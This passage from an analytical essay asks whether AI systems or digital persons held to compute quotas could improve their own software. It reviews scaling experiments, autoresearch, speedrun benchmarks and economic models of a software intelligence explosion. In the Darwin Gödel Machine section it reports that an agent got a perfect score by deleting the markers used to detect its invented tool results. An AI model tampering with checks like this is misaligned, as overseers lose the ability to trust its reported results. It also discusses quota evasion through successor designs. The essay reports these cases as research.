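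A digital person would probably have far more than $10^{18}$ FLOP. An upload at the low end of Sotala's range would use that much in one second, and the cap in Keep the Future Human is a billion times higher. With a budget fixed at $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for all eight years, the same extrapolation gives the full 21,400-fold gain, because $f$ depends on the size of the budget and not on whether it has grown. Most of the gain would have arrived in two jumps, about 850-fold with the Transformer and nearly tenfold with the Chinchilla rule, with little progress in between. So the slow doubling time is evidence that low quotas work better than the historical trend suggests, but not that high quotas do.

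### Methods that help at every size

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models could keep improving if governments froze the supply of compute. They sorted well-known methods into compute-dependent (rising $f$) and compute-independent (flat $f$), and tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2, a compact model with about 50 million parameters and a larger one with about 110 million. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. A method's gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

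| Method | What it changes | Gain, compact model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network at a stable size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data in and out of slow memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less about earlier words | 0.67 | 0.93 |
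| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined 3.5-fold gain is the main evidence that a mind with little compute can improve without getting more. But the gain shrank to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, so $f$ is not flat for these "independent" methods over the range tested. A falling $f$ favours minds with small quotas. It may also be partly an artefact, because the runs stopped long before training was complete (the full-size model needs about 600,000 steps), and a method that speeds up the early stages would look better than it is.

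The evidence on compute-dependent methods is thin because Sanderson and colleagues tested only two. They didn't test the Transformer or mixture of experts, which had some of the largest gains in their survey. The rise towards 1.0 fits their theory, but the figures for the larger model look inconsistent. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the definition above should make the gain at least 1. Multi-query attention is an odd choice for a test of training efficiency, because its benefit comes when the finished model runs. In the original experiments, it cut the time to generate each piece of text from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

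That matters for a quota on running compute, which most of these experiments ignore. FlashAttention is a similar case. It left the number of operations unchanged but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, because the chip spent less time waiting for data. If the law limits the chips a digital person may own, such a method lets the person run faster without exceeding the quota. If the law counts operations as the chip performs them, the count rises faster too.

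Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, interpreted the results in a way more favourable to hardware limits. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argued that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in the history of language models, and that developers needed large amounts of compute to find and validate them. If so, export controls on chips would slow progress, though small improvements would continue. Tom Davidson, who studies the prospect of rapid AI progress, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few projects can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent gain.

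The Transformer's history supports Davidson. In the figures that Sanderson and colleagues collected, the original Transformer took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to match a translation system that had needed $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, and a larger one took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ to match a system that had needed $1.2 \times 10^{21}$. These are gains of about 23-fold and 52-fold, at compute budgets millions of times smaller than those of the largest runs of 2025. The most important scale-dependent method on record was therefore already clearly better in small experiments. Other such methods may have been harder to spot, and researchers could easily discard one that looked worse at every size they could test.

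### What small models cannot settle

The MIT experiments used between $10^{13}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP, and less than $10^{17}$ for the LSTMs. To reach $10^{23}$ FLOP, the researchers extended their curves over five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls heroic. A small error in an exponent grows with each order of magnitude. For example, Kaplan and colleagues misestimated their scaling law partly because they fitted it to small models. The mistake, which the Chinchilla paper later corrected, led developers to use several times the compute they needed.

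Tuning is another weakness. The MIT researchers found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, while the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. The gap between optimisers shrank similarly once other researchers found the right settings for the older one. However, the scaling exponent of the MIT Transformer, 0.094, falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an earlier careful study. A speech experiment by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, but work on machine translation found little difference between several designs, including a hybrid of the two. The claim that $f$ rises for the Transformer is therefore fairly well supported, but the estimate of its value at $10^{23}$ FLOP is much less so.

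Data could change this result in either direction. The MIT researchers did not test it and instead took a threefold gain from the literature as typical of the difference between web datasets. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, $f$ falls, and filtering most benefits a mind with a small quota.

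Post-training is even harder to assess. Its most important recent form is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which taught models to reason at length before they answer. By one estimate in the MIT paper, the benefit for early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, though they needed much more computation per answer. Nobody has measured how that gain varies with scale. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for this stage. Experimenters would also have to control for the several training stages that come before it, and much of its value probably lies in performance on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, for which there is no agreed test.

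The limited indirect evidence points to a rising $f$. A model learns from its successes in this kind of training, so one that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and several studies found that small models level off far below large ones. Forethought thinks the gain probably depends on scale, and Epoch AI suggests that such training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. But a digital person as capable as a human would be well past the point where successes are too rare to learn from, and could presumably learn from practice on almost any problem with a checkable answer.

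### Two forecasts for a fixed budget

Forethought draws two opposite inferences from scale dependence about what would happen if compute stopped growing. The more direct one is that progress would slow. If part of the historical rate came from moving existing methods to larger budgets, that part would end when budgets stopped growing, and the doubling time would be closer to 13 months than to 7 or 8. A fixed limit in a treaty or quota would then remain effective for longer than the usual figures imply.

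The other inference is that past rates are a poor guide. Suppose each level of compute has its own stock of useful methods, which researchers can find only once they can run experiments at that level. Thousands of people have spent a decade exploring the stock at $10^{18}$ FLOP. If training budgets rose to $10^{32}$ FLOP and then stopped, there might be a large unexplored stock, and efficiency could rise quickly with no further growth in compute. Scale would also make the best methods easier to recognise. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold at 2026 budgets.

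The slower forecast has more evidence behind it because it is based on measured curves, although most of its support comes from a single change of architecture. The argument for untouched methods relies mainly on analogy, for example that human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains but can do many calculations that no other primate can. Scale dependence also does not explain all recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause. Ho also sees two ways to make rapid progress on a fixed budget, either a new method with a very steep curve or a large number of flat gains. Ho suspects that both are hard because researchers would otherwise have found them already.

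For digital persons, how much weight each forecast deserves depends on how the quota compares with the compute budgets researchers have already explored. If the quota is low, they would mostly be looking for new methods at scales that others have studied for years. If it exceeds the largest training runs so far, they would be the first to test any method at that scale.

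## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI software

Humans devised nearly all the methods tested in the controlled experiments. A mind under a quota would have to find improvements itself, or at least recognise and install those that others publish, and any trials would use some of its own compute quota. AI systems can now improve training code with little human help, but most of the evidence concerns models much smaller than the AI systems that look for the improvements.

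### Self-modification and successors

An AI system can leave its model unchanged and improve the tools and procedures around it, such as its instructions, its notes or the program that lets it run code. Developers call this software a scaffold. A system can also retrain its model, which changes the parameters of the same network, or design a successor, a new model trained from scratch.

A better scaffold counts as self-improvement for a digital person, because the same mind, with the same memories and character, can do more. Retraining also counts if the person survives it, and survival is a matter of degree. A light update is like a course of study, but a heavy one could overwrite so much that friends would no longer recognise the result.

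Designing a successor is not self-improvement, because the designer does not become more capable, but it still matters to a society that uses quotas to prevent large gaps in ability. Suppose a designer hands its quota to a more capable successor and shuts down. The public register still shows one mind on the same hardware. If the successor also inherits the designer's memories, people may disagree about whether one person has replaced another.

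An emulated brain may be much harder to rewrite than a trained network, partly because nobody may fully understand it. Another reason is that a network comes with the means of changing it: a training program, a measure of error, and a procedure for calculating how each parameter should move to reduce that error. An emulation's parameters come from a brain scan, which provides no equivalent. An emulation can still use better tools and run on faster code that computes exactly the same thing. Engineers can test such code by comparing its output with the old code's.

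### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, set an AI coding agent to work on the training code of a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes its main parts: one file that the agent may edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. A trial goes roughly like this:

1. The agent thinks of a change and edits the file.
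2. The program trains the small model for a fixed short time.
3. The program measures the model's score.
4. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

The time limit works like a small hardware quota, because a change survives only if it gets more out of the same machine time.

The agent ran about 700 trials in two days and kept about 20 changes, fewer than 3%. The trials used a 12-layer model, which takes about five minutes to train, according to the documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's public training code. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100 AI chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests. The changes cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

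A few days earlier, a human contributor had made a larger improvement by finding a better training dataset. Switching to it cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success.

Small gains are also easy to confuse with luck. When Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, three of the models fell short of GPT-2's score, although the average was above it. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged well above that score, so the improvement from those changes is probably real. A mind that tested changes on itself would also need to repeat its tests, and each repeat would use some of its quota.

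Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, older programs that automatically search for good model designs and settings. AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary search. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up online. The criticism is partly right about the first round, which was mostly tuning. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project, and it implemented several changes to the model's architecture. By his account, the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

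Autoresearch is not self-improvement in the sense that matters for a digital person because, as Kahn points out, the agent adjusts a different and much less sophisticated model, not its own parameters. nanochat's documentation compares talking to the trained model to talking to a kindergartener. The experiment does show that an AI system can search for improvements on a fixed machine, at least when trials are short and the score is clear.

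### How long a search takes to pay for itself

A search uses compute that the mind could have spent on something else. In autoresearch, each later training run saves 0.22 hours on eight GPUs, or 1.76 GPU-hours. If the search kept $G$ GPUs busy for 48 hours, the number of later runs needed to repay it is

$$n = \frac{48\,G}{1.76}$$

If the search ran on eight GPUs, as nanochat's example command for a 12-layer model does, it used 384 GPU-hours, as much as 24 full training runs at the old speed. The speedup would then take about 218 later runs to save that much compute. If the search ran on a single GPU, it would take about 27 runs. Neither figure includes the compute used to run the agent, which would certainly count toward a quota on a digital person.

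A mind that retrains itself once a year would never make up the computing time spent on such a search, but a mind that runs continuously benefits constantly from any improvement to its running code. Suppose it pauses for two days, gives its whole machine to the search and finds changes that let it think 12% faster (the ratio of 2.02 to 1.80). It then makes up the two lost days in about 16 days.

The calculation depends heavily on having a small model that takes little compute to test. If the mind had to test each change on a full-size copy of itself, and each test took one day on its whole machine, 700 trials would take almost two years. The same 12% gain would then take nearly 16 more years to make up the lost time. Each failed trial might also produce a damaged person. For an AI person trained in the usual way, small models of the same design are probably good enough for early tests. It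 is less clear what the small version of an uploaded human would be, although engineers could try changes to the simulation code on a piece of brain tissue.

### Speedruns on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. This holds the hardware fixed, much as a quota would. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classified the 77 records that contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

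Gundlach estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* how many operations the record-setting runs used, and found that almost all the gain came from using fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. A quota would not have prevented this progress even if it counted operations instead of chips, because each successive run reached the same loss with fewer operations.

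Gundlach nevertheless puts progress at this scale at only about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach treats the speedrun as a replay of everything researchers learned about training such models between 2019 and 2026, and so spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over seven years. The contributors achieved that gain in two years because many of the methods already existed. In METR's classification, ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented during the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. A digital person with old code and a good library could likewise improve quickly at first, then slow down after catching up with the literature.

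The competition keeps the training text fixed, so its results don't show how much better data would help. Some of the tricks work only at one model size, and the speedrun's founder expects that some will not carry over to larger models. Others clearly do, such as Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that came out of the speedrun and was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

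AI agents did poorly on this task at first. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao and colleagues turned 19 steps of the competition into tests. They gave an agent the code of one record and asked it to reproduce the speedup of the next, either without hints or with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a short paper explaining the method. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. Such agents could not reliably apply a published improvement to their own code, let alone discover one.

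By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, each together with a human. One of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human had noticed. None of the four contributions involved a deep new idea. METR cautions, however, that they look much like recent human contributions and that four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. Nobody outside the teams knows how much guidance the humans gave or how many attempts failed.

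*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) compares the costs of agents and humans by estimating the budget at which humans become better value, called the expenditure horizon. Agents are better value on small budgets because they are cheap, but their progress levels off sooner. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement to the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agents had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, while all the human work on the speedrun cost an estimated $250,000. The agents were therefore better value than humans for roughly the first 1% of improvement and little beyond it.

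### Designing experiments

The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and models have since improved at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that skill separately from programming, using eight research tasks such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, which is the same in every test, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested AI then chooses the next experiment, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100.

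Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the compute that attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. If the human took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while Opus 4.8 had 0.84. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Growth in quality might matter more to a mind with a tight quota and plenty of time, because it can wait for a result but still wants a good one.

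None of this required much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most of the models' better submissions combined published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either: 20% were tuned versions of known recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% modified a known component. Combining known methods is evidently enough to make progress for a while, but it may eventually stop being enough.

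The best human experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. They began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An AI person with the same habit might fill its own code with changes that do nothing or make it slightly worse.

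The tasks were also unusual in having fast, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Improving a person is more like the tasks with hidden scoring, because no single number measures how well someone thinks. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written research proposals with what human researchers later published. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches.

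TasteVal's compute budget excludes the compute the model uses to think, which a quota on a digital person would include. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. The 40 GPU-hours account for at most $100 of that, so at least 64% went to running the AI models. A digital person who both designed and ran the experiments would have to split one quota between the two tasks.

An AI system could save some compute by predicting the results of experiments instead of measuring them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. They compared the models' errors with those of a naive guess that repeats the last score. The models' errors have so far fallen about halfway from that level to the minimum that random variation allows. At the current pace, they would be 90% of the way there by about 2030.

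### Better tools around an unchanged model

In most of these experiments, an AI system improves some other model. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to self-improvement. Its name refers to an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

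The experiment begins with one coding agent, a language model plus a scaffold written in Python. The agent examines its own failures, proposes a change to its scaffold and writes the new version, while the language model stays the same. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it still works. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, including mediocre ones, because an unpromising version sometimes leads to a good one.

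The agents developed better tools for editing files, better ways of managing long texts and a procedure for reviewing their own solutions. Their score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This counts as self-improvement for a digital person, since the mind's parameters stay the same throughout. It also happened in programming, the one area where the skill being tested is also needed to make the next change. An agent that improves its scaffold for diagnosing diseases does not get better at writing scaffolds as a result.

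The experiment also produced a case of cheating. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results. A digital person whose enhancements depended on a test score could similarly raise the score without gaining any ability.

Developers had already made large gains of this kind by hand. The 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues covered tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and extra training on generated data. Most of these techniques raised a benchmark score more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and a few raised it more than a 20-fold increase would have. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools by default, so a mind based on a recent model already has much of this benefit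 and would gain less from the techniques than those figures suggest.

Better scaffolds may still help newer models. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold of Opus 5.0 so that the model had to write a minimum amount of reasoning while it waited for each experiment. The model then searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and set criteria for stopping experiments early. The central estimate is that it used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% more total cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. A mind could use idle time this way under a quota on operations per second, but a quota on total operations would count the extra thinking, which might use more compute than it saved on experiments.

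### The cost of discovery

A strict quota might still work indirectly if discovering better algorithms took more compute than the quota allowed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested a version of this idea on 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Researchers could still have developed the innovations that fell below a given cap.

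About half of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count treats all innovations as equally valuable. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the measured gain in the MIT experiments, took only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and a single machine with eight older GPUs. The Chinchilla rule took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the cap would have ruled it out. Barnett has hardware figures for 23 of the 36 innovations, and nine of these needed more than eight H100s. Seven of the nine are methods for spreading training over many chips, which a mind confined to a few chips has no reason to use.

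An upload could benefit from a different part of the catalogue, the 13 of 36 innovations that compute a mathematically identical result more efficiently, such as FlashAttention. These often need no long training run to test. Many of them exist only to coordinate large numbers of chips, but the principle of getting the same result with less computing work applies at any size.

The experiments in the catalogue used little compute relative to what a digital person needs to run. The reported experiments for all 36 innovations used about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in total. An upload at the low end of Sotala's range, $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, uses that much in 17 days. If the total including unpublished failures were 35 times as large (the ratio of trials to kept changes in autoresearch), the upload would use that much in about 20 months. However, these innovations improved language models, and experiments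 on something as large as an upload would take far more compute.

New discoveries are also taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a non-negligible amount, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the typical one will take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028. A fixed quota would then exclude a growing share of new ideas. But some of the growth probably occurred because researchers had more compute available, not because they needed it. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also turn to methods that work best on little compute, which are the most useful to a mind under a quota.

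## Economic models of whether the gains compound

New ideas in machine learning have been getting harder to find. But an AI system that adopts a good idea becomes a better researcher, which makes the next idea easier to find. If the second effect is stronger, one early improvement could set off a long, accelerating series of improvements on the same hardware. If it is weaker, each gain takes longer than the last, and a legislature has time to lower the quota in response.

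### Returns to research effort

Economic models express this balance as a number, $r$, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Quality here means roughly the algorithmic efficiency $A$, and cumulative effort is all the research done to date.

Suppose an AI system does all the research, and its speed as a researcher is proportional to the quality of its software. Each doubling of quality takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before, but the researcher has meanwhile become twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

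$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

This is less than 1 if $r$ is above 1, and more than 1 if $r$ is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 192 months | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
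| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

At $r = 0.5$ progress never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to matter. At $r = 2$ the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real machine could do that, so modellers add a ceiling on software quality.

The acceleration depends on better software making the researcher more productive. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take $2^{1/r}$ times as long as the last, and progress would slow at any value of $r$. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips every year.

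### The software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research and the supply of hardware stopped growing. They call the case where progress accelerates a software intelligence explosion. To estimate $r$, they compared the growth rate of software efficiency with that of the number of researchers. For example, if efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18, $r$ is 1.5.

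They took efficiency figures from several fields. In image recognition, the best methods of 2017 could match the results of 2012 with one eighteenth of the compute at run time. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts $r$ above 1. But a count of researchers leaves out their computing power, which also grew quickly in those years. If that growth produced some of the gains, extra thinking alone would produce less than the estimate implies.

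Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted for this and simulated the result. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the labour. They guessed that software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Since they took the recent doubling time to be three months, the median case starts with a doubling about every 11 days. After that, doubling times follow the formula above, except that an allowance for researchers duplicating each other's work makes both acceleration and slowdown gentler, and $r$ falls steadily as software nears its ultimate limits.

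They put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate. That percentage depends almost entirely on the ends of the range. The simulation samples $r$ uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. If the lower end were 0.2, that share would drop to 44%.

The simulation also gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress occurring in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from hardware and software at recent rates, although the simulated hardware never grows. Davidson and Houlden equate one such year with a tenfold rise in effective compute, so three years would mean a thousandfold rise in $A$ with $C$ unchanged.

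They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that research requires experiments as well as thinking, experiments use compute, and the compute is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

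Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let $L$ be the amount of thinking and $K$ the compute for experiments, both measured relative to their starting levels. With equal weights, research effort is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ determines how well one input can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are interchangeable. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{LK}$, the Cobb–Douglas form that Davidson and Houlden use. In this form, more thinking always helps. When $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of either input holds research back no matter how much there is of the other.

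To find the greatest speed-up at fixed compute, keep $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$R_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = -0.4$ this is $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 6, so unlimited thinking would make research only about six times as fast. This maximum is very sensitive to $\rho$, falling to about 2 at $\rho = -1.2$ and rising to about 100 at $\rho = -0.15$. It also depends on the weights. If experiments had a weight of 70%, the maximum at $\rho = -0.4$ would be 2.4.

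The labour needed for each further gain rises steeply well before research reaches its maximum speed. At $\rho = -0.4$, doubling the speed of research takes about 5 times the labour, tripling it takes 22 times, and quintupling it takes about 1,700 times. The 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden imagine would speed research up 30-fold under the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights, but less than fivefold at $\rho = -0.4$.

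AI researchers' guesses suggest a milder bottleneck. In interviews for the forecasting project AI 2027, which Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers said they thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The formula with equal weights and $\rho = -0.4$ predicts a 76% slowdown. But the interviews covered only a compute shortage at the current number of researchers, and in an intelligence explosion there would be much less compute relative to research labor.

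The formula limits only the speed of research. A laboratory held to six times the normal speed would still do 60 years' worth of research in ten years. The limit therefore prevents a sudden explosion in capability, but it does not stop a mind from improving over time.

The limit may also rise over time as better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements have done this for both experiments and training runs. If a new method halves the compute needed for both thinking and testing, $L$ and $K$ both double, so $R$ doubles and the bottleneck disappears. However, some ideas may need a test on a model nearly as large as the largest in use. In that case, $K$ is the number of full-size runs the chips can perform, and better algorithms don't increase it if each run still uses as much compute as before.

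### What AI companies' spending shows

Companies' choices between chips and staff should show how well one replaces the other. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, going back as far as 2014. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. This gives an elasticity $\sigma$, the percentage change in that ratio when the relative price changes by 1%, and $\rho$ follows from $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$.

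Measuring compute in raw operations gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58. That makes $\rho$ about 0.6, so there is no upper limit on the speed-up. Counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the margin of error includes zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments gives no speed-up. The data therefore support both extremes, depending on what counts as an experiment.

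The method also partly determined the second result. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year, so the number of full-size experiments could hardly vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the difference, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour or twice the compute.

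### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Without choosing a production function, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the capability of AI models, how much the added capability raises research effort, and how much the added effort raises efficiency further. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these three responses, each measured as the percentage change caused by a 1% increase in the previous quantity, is greater than 1.

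They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which continues the Rosetta Stone method. They estimate that doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. Research effort then has to double with every doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady, or grow by about 15% for each point on the index.

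The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic said in early 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it released its first coding agent. That works out at a 9% productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

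This conclusion depends heavily on the estimated rate of past progress. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess once post-training is included, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold growth a year, which puts the threshold between 13% and 14%, so 9% would not be enough.

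Even a loop that passes the test might produce only a short burst of progress. Amdahl's law illustrates why. If two parts of a computation each use half the compute and AI can improve only one, even a thousandfold gain in that part cuts the total by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs. Some of the easy targets also have limited room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

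### When better algorithms need more compute

The models so far treat efficiency as a simple multiplier of compute. The MIT experiments suggest that much past progress was scale-dependent, and Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version would mean. In the notation $E = A \times C$, they replace the formula with

$$E = \min(A, C) \times C$$

With a quota of 100 units, raising $A$ from 1 to 100 increases effective compute from 100 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further does nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute than the quota allows. If the world worked like this, hardware quotas would limit capability after all, although the limit might be far above the quota the legislature set.

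Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past progress may be a poor guide here. Researchers had ever larger computers, so they looked for methods that suited those machines and had little reason to look for ones that keep improving small models. A mind trying to improve itself on fixed compute would have a strong reason to look for them. Economists call this kind of response to scarcity directed technical change. Academic laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some work of this kind. Nobody knows whether enough such methods exist, so the argument weakens the historical evidence for a limit but doesn't show that there is none.

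### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research inside the leading companies that observers could look for the feedback directly. Faster progress alone is weak evidence of this feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that could have sped up progress even if humans had done all the research.

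In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible, because such help can matter to a laboratory without accelerating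 its progress. The October statement is more informative because it refers to a measured trend.

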